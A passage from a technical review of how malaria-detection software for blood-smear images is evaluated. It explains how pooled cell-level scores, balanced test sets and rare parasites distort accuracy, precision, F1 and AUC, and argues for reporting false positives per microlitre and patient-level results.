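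The software wrongly counted 34% of the healthy people's images as infected, with about 23 images per person. If the errors had been independent, a majority of images would have been wrong for only about 5% of people, or two or three of the 50. The software misdiagnosed 13, so its specificity was 74%, while its sensitivity was 98.7% (296 of 300). A vote among images cancels random errors, but it cannot correct the diagnosis when a patient's whole slide is dirty. The true specificity may be even lower than 74%, since the researchers chose the cut-off of two parasites after looking at results that included these 50 people.

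Kassim and colleagues report 92.3% overall accuracy for these patients, counting a wrong species as an error. Six in seven had malaria, so the figure mostly reflects accuracy on infected patients.

### How pooling hides the patients who fail

A pooled score weights each patient by the number of cells they contribute. In Delahunt and colleagues' four-patient example, the heavily infected patient supplies 50,000 of every 50,900 parasites, so software that detects only that infection still scores 98%.

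Pooled sensitivity can also understate how well the software diagnoses patients. If it failed on that patient and found every parasite in the other three, its pooled sensitivity would be 1.8%, but it would diagnose 75% of the patients correctly. The two results differ in which patients the software fails on, which a pooled figure does not show.

Real collections are just as uneven. The 150 patients whose slides Yang and colleagues photographed had between 8 and 3,130 annotated parasites each, so the patient with the most parasites counts about 391 times as much in a cell-level score as the patient with the fewest. Patients with few parasites contribute least to the score even though they are the hardest to diagnose.

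False positives have the same problem. Guemas and colleagues measured a 0.04% error rate, but 40 healthy people had no false alarms, while 14 averaged nearly three each. Delahunt and colleagues point out that repeating the calculation on random subsets of the pooled cells does not reveal such differences, because every subset contains a similar mixture of patients. The results will look stable however much the patients differ. Measuring the variation between patients requires a separate score for each one.

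### What cell-level scores are good for

Cell-level scores are still useful while researchers build the software. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its error on individual examples, and the NIH dataset has 27,558 labelled cells but only 200 patient diagnoses. Researchers also learn little about what to fix from a wrong diagnosis, since a false positive might come from a platelet, a scratch or a blurred photograph.

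Errors on individual objects do show what to fix. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on their test patients fell below 75% when they trained on randomly chosen patches of background, most of which were clean and easy. Training on dark spots that resembled parasites worked much better. Kassim and colleagues used their detector's false positives to train a second network to reject them. The share of infected patients given the correct species rose from 91% to 96.7%.

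Delahunt, Jaiswal and colleagues (2019), in *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images*, show how to use object data without letting a few patients dominate. They trained their thin-film system on slides from more than 12 countries. They capped the number of parasites and the number of distractors that any one slide could contribute to training, so that a few heavily infected or dirty slides would not crowd out the rest. They drew 80% of the distractors from those that an earlier filter had misclassified as parasites. When they checked a network's object scores, they also looked for single slides with an outsized effect, because one heavily infected patient with faintly stained parasites could lower the whole score while representing only one kind of failure.

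Cell scores also help when a study has few patients. With 50 healthy people, each misdiagnosis changes the specificity by two percentage points, and a modest improvement in the software may not change anyone's diagnosis. Testing thousands of cells can reveal a smaller difference, provided that the researchers account for the similarity between cells from one patient. A pooled score can also show, without a clinical trial, that a system is not ready. Delahunt and colleagues, in their later paper on metrics, give the example of a system that produces 5,000 false positives per microlitre but needs to detect 100 parasites per microlitre.

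A good pooled score, by contrast, does not show that a system is ready. The 2019 thin-film system's developers published both kinds of result. The networks reached an AUC of 0.99 on objects, but at the setting that gave the correct answer for 90% of uninfected people, the software still produced an average of about 1,600 false positives per microlitre, or 16 for every parasite in a patient at 100 p/µL. Although that was the lowest figure among the six thin-film systems the developers compared, they still left diagnosis to a companion system for thick films. They also warn that adding easy distractors to the test set, such as obvious specks of dirt, raises the AUC even if the software makes just as many mistakes per microlitre.

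Object scores may not even rank competing systems correctly for diagnosis. Guemas and colleagues compared three detectors on the same 170 people. The detectors scored 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73 on mean average precision, a standard summary of how well a detector finds and labels objects. But they named the correct parasite, or correctly found none, in 116, 116 and 114 people respectively.

Researchers can keep much of the detail in cell scores by calculating them separately for each patient. For each infected patient, they record the share of parasites that the software finds (S), and for each uninfected patient, the number of false positives per microlitre (F). These are still object-level measures that developers can use to compare software versions, but they also show how much results vary between patients. S is unreliable for patients with very few parasites. F requires slides from people without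 malaria, which are easier to obtain and need no parasite annotation.

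## Correcting scores for the rarity of parasites

Few papers on malaria software report S and F for each patient. Most report accuracy, precision, F1 or AUC, often on a test set in which half of the cells contain parasites. In a patient at 100 p/µL, only one red cell in 50,000 is infected. A classifier with an excellent score on the test set can therefore be useless for such a patient, but a reader who knows its sensitivity and specificity can correct the score with simple arithmetic.

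### What a balanced test set conceals

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 97% of infected cells and 97% of uninfected ones. The table applies those rates to a balanced test set and to all the red cells in 1 µL of blood from two patients, one heavily infected and one with the parasite density a test must detect.

| | Balanced test set | 1 µL at 10,000 p/µL | 1 µL at 100 p/µL |
|---|---|---|---|
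| Infected cells | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Uninfected cells | 5,000 | 4,990,000 | 4,999,900 |
| Infected cells flagged | 4,850 | 9,700 | 97 |
| Uninfected cells flagged | 150 | 149,700 | 149,997 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Precision | 97% | 6.1% | 0.065% |
| F1 | 97% | 11.5% | 0.13% |

In the patient at 100 p/µL, only about one in 1,550 flagged cells contains a parasite. Nearly all red cells in both patients are uninfected, so the number of false alarms hardly differs between them. Precision falls because there are fewer parasites to find.

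Bayes' theorem gives the precision for any mixture of cells. If π is the share of the cells that are infected,

precision = (π × sensitivity) ÷ (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

Even a specificity of 99.9% is too low for a patient at 100 p/µL. A sample of 200,000 of the patient's red cells, or 0.04 µL of blood, contains about four parasites, and the software wrongly flags about 200 uninfected cells. On a balanced test set, the same software could have a precision of 99.9%.

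Published classifiers make many more errors than that. *EMFE* reports a precision of 95.8% on the balanced NIH cells, where its classifier flagged 4.1% of the uninfected cells. At 5 million red cells per µL, that rate gives about 205,000 false positives per µL, or about 2,000 for every parasite at 100 p/µL. The true number on a whole film could be lower, since some of the flagged cells may be parasites that the annotator missed, or higher, because the NIH cell images leave out the debris, stain precipitate, platelets and white cells that a real film contains. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the classifier would produce about 200 false positives for every parasite.

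The same calculation works for any paper that publishes its confusion matrix. *A CNN-Based Malaria Diagnosis from Blood Cell Images* (Abir and Hossain, 2025) reported 96% accuracy on a nearly balanced test set of NIH cells. Its network flagged 43 of 1,240 uninfected cells (3.5%) as infected, equivalent to about 173,000 false positives per microlitre of blood.

A small test set cannot show that a classifier is good enough, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on it. If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. A classifier that correctly labelled all 13,779 uninfected cells in the NIH dataset could therefore have a false positive rate of 0.02%, or about 1,100 false positives per microlitre. At 100 parasites per microlitre, that is 11 false positives for every parasite. Ruling out more than 100 false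 positives per microlitre would take about 150,000 uninfected cells without an error, and more in practice, because errors cluster within slides.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of rarity with financial data, where they could check every detection. Their program looked for sudden price moves in US stock-index futures as signs of an official economic announcement. They ran it on three lists of dates, with real announcements on 100%, 82% and 10.5% of them, and its precision was 100%, 91% and 18%. The first list couldn't be used to measure false alarms, because every date on it had an announcement. For the third list, the formula above predicted a precision of 17.7%, whereas averaging the first two results would have given about 96%. The program's sensitivity also fell, from 90% on the first list to about two thirds on the others, so a detector's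 error rates can change along with the mixture, but the formula explains most of the fall in precision.

### Accuracy, precision and F1

In the table, accuracy stays at 97% while precision falls sharply. A program that called every cell uninfected would be 99.998% accurate for a patient with 100 p/µL.

Precision at least reflects false alarms, but a precision measured on heavily infected patients does not apply to lightly infected ones. Delahunt and colleagues give the example of software that finds every parasite and has a precision of 0.99 on samples with 10,000 p/µL. It produces about 100 false positives per microlitre. In a patient at 100 p/µL, there would be as many false positives as parasites, so the precision would be about 0.5.

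Dehbi and colleagues acknowledge that their test set is artificially balanced, and advise recalculating predictive values for the local malaria prevalence. This could mislead readers, because local prevalence usually means the share of *patients* with malaria, while their classifier labels *cells*. Their adjusted network found 97% of parasitized cells and flagged about 8% of uninfected ones. Entering a patient prevalence of 10% into the formula gives a positive predictive value of 57%, but entering the share of infected cells in a patient with 100 parasites/µL, one in 50,000, gives 0.02%.

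F1 has the same problem because it is calculated from precision. It can also give the same score to systems that would perform differently on patients with few parasites. Suppose two systems examine a microlitre of blood containing 100 parasites. System A finds 90 and flags 20 harmless objects, while system B finds 75 and flags no harmless objects. Both have an F1 of 0.857. In a microlitre from a patient with only 10 p/µL, system A would find nine parasites and still flag about 20 harmless objects, while system B would find seven or eight parasites with no false positives. Delahunt and colleagues conclude that F1 has no clinical utility.

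Other combined scores also change with the proportion of positive cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, gives the example of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, drops from 0.70 on the development data to 0.56 when the disease becomes rarer, although the classifier has not changed.

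Papers on software that finds objects in whole photographs usually report average precision, which summarises precision over a range of cut-offs, or its mean over several classes (mAP). *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, advises against comparing average precision between datasets, because precision depends on how common the objects are. Adeniji and colleagues report an mAP of 0.755 for their parasite-only detector. At a low cut-off, the detector marked 2,080 real parasites and 1,979 false ones, a precision of 51%. If the same 412 photographs had contained a tenth as many parasites, it would have marked about 208 real ones and the same 1,979 false ones, a precision below 10%.

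### ROC curves and AUC

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many cells are infected, so neither does the ROC curve that plots them. This makes AUC easier to compare between datasets, but it also means AUC does not reflect how rare parasites are.

An AUC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1% of uninfected cells score higher than a parasite. At 100 p/µL there are 50,000 uninfected cells for every infected one, so, as Delahunt and colleagues show, a nearly perfect AUC can coexist with 50 false positives for every parasite. By the same calculation, *EMFE*'s AUC of 0.977 corresponds to more than 1,100 false positives per parasite.

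These numbers are averages, and very different software can have the same AUC. If 99.8% of parasites outscored every uninfected cell and the other 0.2% received random scores, the AUC would also be 0.999. That software could find nearly every parasite without false alarms, yet it would have the same AUC as software that always produces 50 false positives per parasite.

When parasites are rare, only the far left of the ROC curve matters, where the false positive rate is tiny. If there are D distractors for each parasite, Delahunt and colleagues suggest taking the leftmost 1/D of the plot and stretching it to full width, so that equal distances on the two axes represent equal numbers of parasites and false alarms. With 20 distractors per parasite, this is the first 5% of the plot. With 50,000, it is the first 0.002%, or 2 micrometres of a plot 10 cm wide.

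*ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also warns that AUC can look misleadingly high when true negatives dominate, and prefers the area under the precision-recall curve for rare conditions. But the precision-recall curve helps only if the test set has a realistic mix of infected and uninfected cells. On the balanced NIH cells, *EMFE*'s area under that curve is 0.981, slightly higher than its AUC.

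Thick smears add another difficulty because researchers must decide what counts as a distractor. They might include only spots that closely resemble parasites, any dark blob, or even every pixel. Adding easy distractors raises the AUC.

For example, suppose 1 µL of blood contains 100 parasites and 400 spots that closely resemble them. The software flags 90 parasites and 100 of the other spots, so its specificity is 75%. Its AUC, calculated from this single cut-off, is 0.825. The researchers then add 9,600 pale specks to the test set, and the software rejects them all. Specificity rises to 99% and the AUC to 0.945. The software still finds 90 parasites and produces 100 false positives per microlitre, and its precision is still 47%.

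A patient-level ROC curve avoids this problem, but it still depends on which patients the researchers tested. Delahunt and colleagues point out that the same software will have a higher AUC on heavily infected patients than on patients with fewer parasites.

### An early test on balanced and unbalanced patches

A 2019 study by Yang and colleagues shows several of these effects. They first tested their thick-smear network by cross-validation on 120 patients. It reached 92.6% sensitivity, 94.3% specificity and 94.3% precision, which is consistent with a test on equal numbers of parasite and background patches. They then ran the full software on the 30 patients kept out of training, where only 7% of the 187,500 candidates were parasites. Specificity rose to 98.4%, but precision fell to 79.0%.

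With the first test's sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a precision of 55% at 7% parasites. The network reached 79% because it flagged fewer background patches, but its sensitivity fell to 82.7%. The two tests used different patients, and their background patches may not have been equally difficult, so the fall in precision from 94% to 79% does not measure the effect of rarity alone.

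Yang and colleagues also ran three standard networks on the same candidates. Each network's false positives per photograph can be calculated from its published sensitivity and precision, then compared with the roughly eight from the researchers' own network.

| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | False positives per photograph | Sensitivity at 98.4% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' own | 97.3% | 0.973 | 79% | 8 | 83% |
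| AlexNet | 96.3% | 0.970 | 70% | 12 | 78% |
| VGG19 | 93.7% | 0.970 | 53% | 27 | 67% |
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 0.955 | 54% | 24 | 60% |

ResNet50 was 94% accurate, but nearly half of the parasites it reported were false positives. VGG19 and the researchers' own network differed by less than 0.004 in AUC, but at the same specificity VGG19 detected 67% of the parasites and the researchers' network detected 83%.

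The specificities depend on the researchers' decision to take 500 candidates from each photograph. If they had taken 1,000, most of the extra candidates would have been fainter spots that the network rejects easily. If the network had rejected all of them, its specificity would have risen from 98.4% to 99.2% with the same eight false positives per photograph.

These patients also had far more parasites than a difficult case, averaging 34 per photograph. For a patient with one parasite per photograph, the software would find about 0.8 parasites and report eight false ones in each photograph, a precision of roughly 9%.

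### What to report instead

Delahunt and colleagues recommend reporting false positives per microlitre of blood, the quantity F. It has the same unit as parasitaemia, so a reader can compare the two directly. F does not depend on the number of easy distractors or parasites in the test set. Published work still rarely reports it. *Deep learning applications in parasite microscopy*, a review of the field, lists 19 abbreviations for the scores and summary statistics in its table of studies, and none stands for a count per volume of blood.

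Researchers often report false positives per image, but images cover different amounts of blood. A conventional thick-smear field with 20 white cells contains 0.0025 µL. Autoscope, an automated microscope, photographs 324 fields to cover about 0.1 µL, according to *Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis*, so each field contains about 0.0003 µL. Eight false positives per image would be about 3,200 per microlitre for the conventional fields and 26,000 for Autoscope. At 100 parasites per microlitre, there is an average of one parasite in every 4 conventional fields and about one in every 32 Autoscope fields.

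A single value of F describes the software at one cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more parasites and raises F. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve shows the whole range of cut-offs by plotting the share of parasites found against the number of false positives. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, trace it to a 1977 paper by Bunch and colleagues. It suits software that searches a photograph because an ordinary ROC curve requires a count of true negatives, and a search has no natural list of them (*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, 2021). *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detection, points out that an ROC curve based on one decision per image also treats one false alarm the same as twenty.

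To draw the curve, researchers run the software on slides with annotated parasites and choose a cut-off for the object score. The fraction of parasites found gives the vertical position of one point. The number of false positives per unit volume of blood, preferably measured on slides from uninfected people, gives the horizontal position. Repeating this for other cut-offs gives the rest of the curve.

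Most FROC curves in medical imaging plot false positives per image on the horizontal axis. Delahunt and colleagues plot them per unit volume instead, and *Improving the Quantitative Analysis of Breast Microcalcifications* had similarly used false positives per square centimetre in mammography. For malaria, *Assessment of Expert-Level Automated Detection of Plasmodium falciparum* used FROC and precision-recall curves to score cells in thin smears.

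A variant called the alternative FROC (AFROC) curve replaces the number of false positives with the share of negative images with at least one. This keeps the horizontal axis between 0 and 1, but it suits malaria films poorly. If the image is a patient's whole film, nearly every healthy person will have at least one false positive at most cut-offs, so 100 and 5,000 false positives per microlitre would look the same.

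With S and F from the curve, anyone can calculate the precision at the parasitaemia of interest, P:

precision at P = (S × P) ÷ (S × P + F)

The following invented example shows three points on one FROC curve.

| Cut-off | S | F (per µL) | Precision at 10,000 p/µL | Precision at 1,000 p/µL | Precision at 100 p/µL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2,000 | 83% | 32% | 4.5% |
| Medium | 85% | 200 | 98% | 81% | 30% |
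| High | 60% | 20 | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

At 10,000 p/µL, the medium cut-off has the best F1, at 0.91. At 100 p/µL, the high cut-off is best, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.44 for the medium one. Tuning software on heavily infected slides therefore tends to produce a cut-off that is too low for patients with few parasites, who are the hardest to diagnose.

Precision at P still doesn't measure how well a method diagnoses patients. A clinic can allow for a steady background of false positives by setting the decision threshold above it, so how much F varies between patients matters more than its average.

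Published curves should also show their uncertainty. Sun and colleagues give a method for calculating a confidence interval for sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, and they tested it on software that detects lung lesions. The method assumes that the number of false positives per person follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if errors occurred independently at the same rate in everyone. Malaria smears are unlikely to meet that condition because their false positives cluster, so it is safer to calculate the interval by resampling whole patients.

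### Balancing the training data

Balanced training data is still legitimate, as is the extra training on difficult distractors described earlier. A million randomly chosen red cells from a patient at 100 p/µL contain about 20 infected ones, so a network that learned to label every cell uninfected would make almost no errors. Yang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of parasite and background patches to improve their network.

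However, balanced training changes what the network's scores mean. When a well-calibrated network trained on equal numbers of infected and uninfected cells gives a cell a score of 0.99, the odds that the cell is infected are 99 to 1 in a balanced set. In blood with one infected cell per 50,000, the odds are 99 to 50,000, or about a 0.2% chance. A cell would need a score of 0.99998 to have an even chance of being infected. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends estimating how common the condition will be in use, then recalibrating the scores and choosing the decision rule to match. Dehbi and colleagues chose their F2 cut-off on a balanced validation set, so it suits samples in which half of the cells are infected.

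Researchers should therefore divide the patients into training and test sets first, then rebalance only the training set. They may still include extra infected cells in the test set to measure sensitivity, because sensitivity does not depend on the number of uninfected cells. The specificity estimate is also valid if the uninfected cells are a random sample of those on the films, rather than the cleanest examples.

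To get a realistic precision at 100 parasites/µL from a balanced test set, researchers can count each uninfected cell 50,000 times. Abir and Hossain's network found 1,174 infected cells and wrongly flagged 43 uninfected ones, a precision of 96.5%. With this weighting, the 43 false alarms count as 2,150,000, and the precision falls to 0.05%.

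## Comparing results from thin and thick smears

Counting each uninfected cell 50,000 times gives a realistic precision for thin smears, because the software classifies red cells and a microlitre of blood holds about 5 million of them. Thick smears have no such fixed count to base the correction on, because the red cells have burst and the software instead classifies whatever spots it picks out as possible parasites. Two programs can pick out very different numbers of spots from the same slide.

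### What the percentages count

For thin smears, each percentage point of specificity below 100% adds about 50,000 false positives per microlitre with any software. For thick smears, the number depends on how many candidates the screening step selects. Yang and colleagues took 500 candidates from every photograph. If a photograph covers 20 white cells, or 0.0025 µL, that makes 200,000 candidates per microlitre, so each percentage point adds only 2,000 false positives per microlitre.

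Yu and colleagues report patient-grouped tests for both formats, with similar specificities of 97.2% for thin-smear cells and 97.4% for thick-smear patches. The thin-smear specificity corresponds to 140,000 false positives per microlitre. If the thick-smear software took 500 candidates from each photograph and each photograph covered 20 white cells, its specificity corresponds to about 12 false positives per photograph, or 5,000 per microlitre, which is nearly 30 times fewer than for thin smears.

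Cropping can shrink the thick-smear denominator much further. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) tested a thick-smear system on 683 crops from 60 photographs. Of these crops, 507 contain parasites, 64 contain white cells, and 112 contain neither. That is about three parasite-free crops per photograph, compared with more than 460 parasite-free candidates per photograph from Yang and colleagues' screening step. Three quarters of the crops contain parasites, against 7% of Yang and colleagues' candidates. Specificity on these crops therefore reflects how the researchers cropped the photographs as much as how well the software rejects debris.

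Some researchers avoid the problem by classifying whole photographs, but accuracy then depends on the proportion of photographs that are infected. The test in *CT-Malaria Detection via Adaptive-Weighted Deep Learning Models* used 1,139 infected and 1,071 uninfected thick-smear photographs, and 1,064 infected and 270 uninfected thin-smear photographs. A program that labelled every photograph infected would be 52% accurate on the thick smears and 80% accurate on the thin ones.

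### How much blood a perfect reader needs

Thin and thick smears also differ in how much blood a reader can examine. Even a reader who recognises every parasite will miss an infection if the examined blood contains none.

The number of parasites in a small volume follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur independently. If the patient has P parasites per microlitre and the reader examines V microlitres, the average number of parasites is λ = P × V, and

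chance of exactly k parasites = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With k = 0 this becomes e^(−λ), so

chance of at least one parasite = 1 − e^(−P × V)

*Driving down Poisson error can offset classification error in clinical tasks* (Delahunt, Mehanian and Horning, 2024) applies this to a count of 500 white cells, which corresponds to 0.0625 µL of blood at 8,000 white cells per microlitre. At 50 p/µL, that volume contains an average of 3.1 parasites, and at least one in 95.6% of cases, so 50 p/µL is roughly the perfect reader's limit of detection. The condition printed in the paper requires more than one parasite, but the paper's wording and result require only one. The printed condition would be met only 82% of the time at 50 p/µL, and would raise the limit to about 76 p/µL.

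The chance of finding a parasite reaches 95% when P × V is 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The perfect reader's limit of detection is therefore 3 ÷ V.

| Blood examined | Volume (µL) | Average parasites at 50 p/µL | At least one, at 50 p/µL | At least one, at 100 p/µL | Limit of detection (p/µL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 red cells, thin | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7,500 |
| 200 white cells, thick | 0.025 | 1.25 | 71.3% | 91.8% | 120 |
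| 200,000 red cells, thin | 0.04 | 2.0 | 86.5% | 98.2% | 75 |
| 500 white cells, thick | 0.0625 | 3.1 | 95.6% | 99.8% | 48 |
| 800 white cells, thick | 0.1 | 5.0 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 30 |
| 2,000 white cells, thick | 0.25 | 12.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12 |

A reader that detected every parasite in 2,000 red cells on a thin smear would still miss 98 of every 100 patients with 50 parasites/µL. To examine the same volume of blood as 500 white cells on a thick smear, it would need to read about 312,000 red cells.

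Conversions between blood volume and cell counts are easy to get wrong. In their paper on metrics, Delahunt and colleagues recommend examining at least 0.05 µL to detect 100 p/µL, and equate that volume with 200 white cells or 250,000 red cells. The red cell figure is correct, but 0.05 µL contains 400 white cells. They want at least a couple of parasites in the sample. At 100 p/µL, 0.05 µL contains two or more parasites 96% of the time, but the volume containing 200 white cells does so only 71% of the time.

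The volume of blood that 500 white cells represent also depends on the patient's white cell count. Peru's guidelines assume 6,000 white cells per microlitre, so 500 cells would represent 0.083 µL. In a patient with 12,000 per microlitre, they represent only 0.042 µL, and the chance of at least one parasite at 50 p/µL is about 88%, compared with 95.6% at 8,000 white cells per microlitre. Delahunt and colleagues (2019) report that thick and thin counts from one patient can differ by 30%, partly because parasites are lost during staining. If staining removed 30% of the parasites, the limit for 500 white cells would rise from 48 to about 68 p/µL.

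Sampling affects parasite counts as well as diagnoses. A Poisson count with mean λ has a relative error of 1/√λ. At 16,000 p/µL, the density at which WHO's research protocol switches from thick to thin smears, 500 white cells correspond to about 1,000 parasites, which gives a sampling error of 3%. The 2,000 red cells that the protocol then requires contain an average of 6.4 parasites, which gives an error of 40%. Software has less trouble than human readers with crowded thick fields, and Delahunt and colleagues report that it can count parasites on thick smears at densities up to about 80,000 p/µL.

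All of this applies to readers who must see a parasite. In *Detection of malaria infection from parasite-free blood smears*, Bourriez, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether infection also changes the rest of the blood. They photographed ten thin-smear fields from each of 632 people in Benin who had no fever and no parasites visible to a microscopist. A sensitive genetic test, quantitative PCR, had found parasite DNA in half of them. The best model told the two groups apart with 62% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), 67% sensitivity and 57% specificity. Unnoticed parasites are unlikely to explain this, because if each field held 200 red cells, ten fields would contain a parasite in only 2% of people at 50 p/µL. The infected group had slightly rounder red cells with paler centres. The signal is too weak for diagnosis, and the researchers acknowledge that anaemia from other causes might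 look similar.

### Volume against clarity

Parasites in a thick smear lie at different depths, so a single photograph leaves some of them out of focus. The smear also lacks the whole red cells that would help distinguish a parasite from a speck of stain. *P. falciparum*, the deadliest species, is harder to identify because its large, distinctive mature parasites stick to the walls of small blood vessels, leaving mostly young "ring" forms in the circulating blood. After drug treatment, rings often lose their visible cytoplasm and look like dark dots, similar to a common type of distractor.

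Yang and colleagues tried two general-purpose object detectors on their thick-smear photographs, and both missed many parasites. The average parasite measured 44 by 44 pixels in a photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, less than 0.02% of the area. However, thick smears contain many white cells, which software can use as a colour reference because their nuclei stain like those of parasites.

Telling *P. vivax*, *P. ovale* and *P. malariae* apart still requires a thin smear in most cases, but software can usually separate *P. falciparum* from the other species on a thick smear alone. Where that distinction is enough to choose a treatment, a clinic may not need the thin smear.

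The main drawback of thin smears is that software must examine 500,000 red cells to cover 0.1 µL of blood, which Delahunt and colleagues (2019) call unworkable. A good field in their images contained about 400 well-separated red cells, so 0.1 µL would take 1,250 good fields. Their slides yielded about 200 fields each, or at most 80,000 cells. At that volume, even a perfect reader's limit of detection would be about 190 p/µL. Many fields also have fewer well-separated cells, because red cells clump and large parts of a hand-spread smear are unusable.

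Better equipment can reduce the problem. The miLab, an automated device from the Korean company Noul, examines about 200,000 red cells on a thin smear, while the EasyScan GO microscope scans more than 0.1 µL of blood on a thick smear. The miLab uses a cartridge for each test, so examining more blood than one cartridge allows would double the cost of consumables. Scanning more of a thick smear takes only more time, though that can still matter in a busy clinic.

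### An automated thin-film system

Because of these limits, Delahunt and colleagues designed their 2019 thin-film system to identify species and count parasites in heavy infections. They collected 323,000 fields of view from 765 patients, on slides that field clinics had prepared. The microscope photographed each field of view at seven focal depths, and the software had about 15 minutes to process each slide on an ordinary laptop.

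The software discards blurred and empty fields, then separates single red cells from clumps by size. It counts only the single cells and easily counted pairs. Separating the cells in a clump takes a lot of computing, and mistakes would distort the count, so the microscope photographs more fields until it has 20,000 single cells. At 80,000 p/µL, the density above which the system relies on thin smears for counting, these cells contain about 320 parasites, with a sampling error of 6%.

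To find parasites, the software combines the colour channels into a grey image that makes purple objects stand out. A fast classifier based on shape and colour removes most non-parasite objects, and a neural network classifies the rest. The software does this separately for rings and mature parasites, which look very different. It counts parasites from the rings and identifies the species mostly from the mature parasites.

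The system's median counting error was 18% on 24 test slides with careful laboratory counts, and 31% on 81 slides counted in the field. Drug-resistance studies ideally need an error below 25%, and only 38% of the field slides met that standard. Errors in the field counts probably explain part of the higher error on these slides.

Species identification worked well only for the common species. The software identified 28 of 30 *P. vivax* samples, 7 of 10 *P. falciparum*, 4 of 9 *P. ovale* and 2 of 3 *P. malariae*. The paper's text lists 20 *P. vivax* samples, but its results table contains 30. The researchers expected the *P. falciparum* figure to rise to 94% with their companion system for thick films. WHO's standard for expert readers is 90%.

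### Why most papers use thin smears

Research has concentrated on thin smears, which clinics use less than thick smears for detection. *An interactive mindmap of blood film images for automated malaria diagnosis* (Isewon, Adegoke and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 71 image datasets from studies published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 44 contained only thin smears, 13 contained only thick smears, and six contained both. *Supporting Malaria Diagnosis Using Deep Learning and Data Augmentation* (Hoyos and Hoyos, 2024) also found few thick-smear studies, even though WHO recommends thick smears for microscopic diagnosis.

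Beck, who advises Noul, writes that developers rarely use thick smears because the images are complex and full of distractors, and that relying on thin films significantly reduces sensitivity.

The supply of data is probably just as important. The NIH cell images are free, labelled, balanced and already cut into single cells, so a researcher can train a classifier without finding cells, estimating volumes or diagnosing anyone. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic*, a systematic review, notes that studies generally use NIH data, with overly idealised staining, and mostly validate their models internally. Studies often leave patient-level results to future work. For example, *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis* presents a thin-smear cell classifier but does not yet combine its predictions across fields.

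### Two nearly equal accuracies

In *Evaluating the Performance of Deep Learning Frameworks for Malaria Parasite Detection*, Uzun Ozsahin, Mustapha and colleagues (2022) compared thin and thick smears by training the same small network on each. The network correctly classified 96.03% of 8,268 thin-smear test images and 96.97% of 6,000 thick-smear test images, and they concluded that it performed better with thick smears.

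The thin-smear images are almost certainly single cells. The researchers list 148 thin-smear patients with *P. falciparum*, 171 with *P. vivax* and 45 uninfected. The *P. falciparum* and uninfected counts match an NIH collection of whole photographs, which *A COCO-Formatted Instance-Level Dataset for Plasmodium Falciparum Detection in Giemsa-Stained Blood Smears* (2025) describes as 193 patients with five images each. That collection has only 965 photographs, whereas 8,268 is 30% of the 27,558 NIH cell images, rounded up, and the researchers set aside 30% of their data for testing. They don't mention grouping the images by patient, so cells from the same patient probably appear in both the training and test sets.

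It is less clear what the thick-smear images show. The 6,000 test images imply a total of 20,000, from 350 patients. According to Yu and colleagues, the 150 patients with *P. falciparum* and the 50 uninfected people in the NIH thick-smear collection supplied 2,967 photographs. If the 20,000 images were all original photographs, the 150 patients with *P. vivax* would have had to supply more than 110 each. The images are more likely to be crops or altered copies, and the researchers do not explain how they chose them.

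The published table of errors is also confusing because it lists correctly classified uninfected images as true positives. Under the only reading that fits the totals and the published precision, the network found 3,896 of 4,027 infected thin-smear images and wrongly flagged 197 of 4,241 uninfected ones. On thick smears, it found 2,900 of 2,950 infected images and wrongly flagged 132 of 3,050 uninfected ones. That makes 182 errors, but the text repeats the thin-smear figure of 328.

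Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.94 percentage points if the images were independent, but they are not, and the result seems to come from a single training run per format. When Hou and colleagues retrained their network on the NIH cells, accuracy varied by about a point between runs. Among three standard networks in the same study, VGG16 and InceptionV3 scored higher on thin smears than on thick ones (91% against 79%, and 82% against 76%), while ResNet50 scored higher on thick smears (70% against 66%).

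Even a reliable gap would not show which smear is better for diagnosis. If the network had scored 100% on both, it would find 2% of patients at 50 p/µL by examining 2,000 red cells in a thin smear, and 96% by examining the blood around 500 white cells in a thick smear. Thick smears are better for finding infections because they contain more blood, and accuracy per image does not account for that.

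The thin-smear false positive rate of 4.6% equals about 230,000 false positives per microlitre of blood. The thick-smear result cannot be converted in this way because the volume of blood represented by the 3,050 uninfected images is unknown.

### Putting both formats on one scale

To compare a thin-smear system with a thick-smear one, researchers can express both in microlitres of blood.

1. **Measure the volume for each patient.** On thin smears, divide the number of red cells classified by 5 million. Leave out any clumps that the software skipped. On thick smears, divide the number of white cells in the photographs by 8,000. Use the patient's own cell counts where they are available.
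2. **Calculate F from uninfected people.** Divide each person's false positives by the volume examined.
3. **Calculate S from the whole pipeline.** Count every annotated parasite in the examined blood, including those that the cell-finding or screening step missed.
4. **Work out the sampling limit.** Divide 3 by the volume. No improvement to the classifier can lower this limit for software that must find a parasite.
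5. **Compare at the same parasite density.** At 100 p/µL, for example, list the parasites the software should find (100 × S × V) beside the false positives it should produce (F × V).

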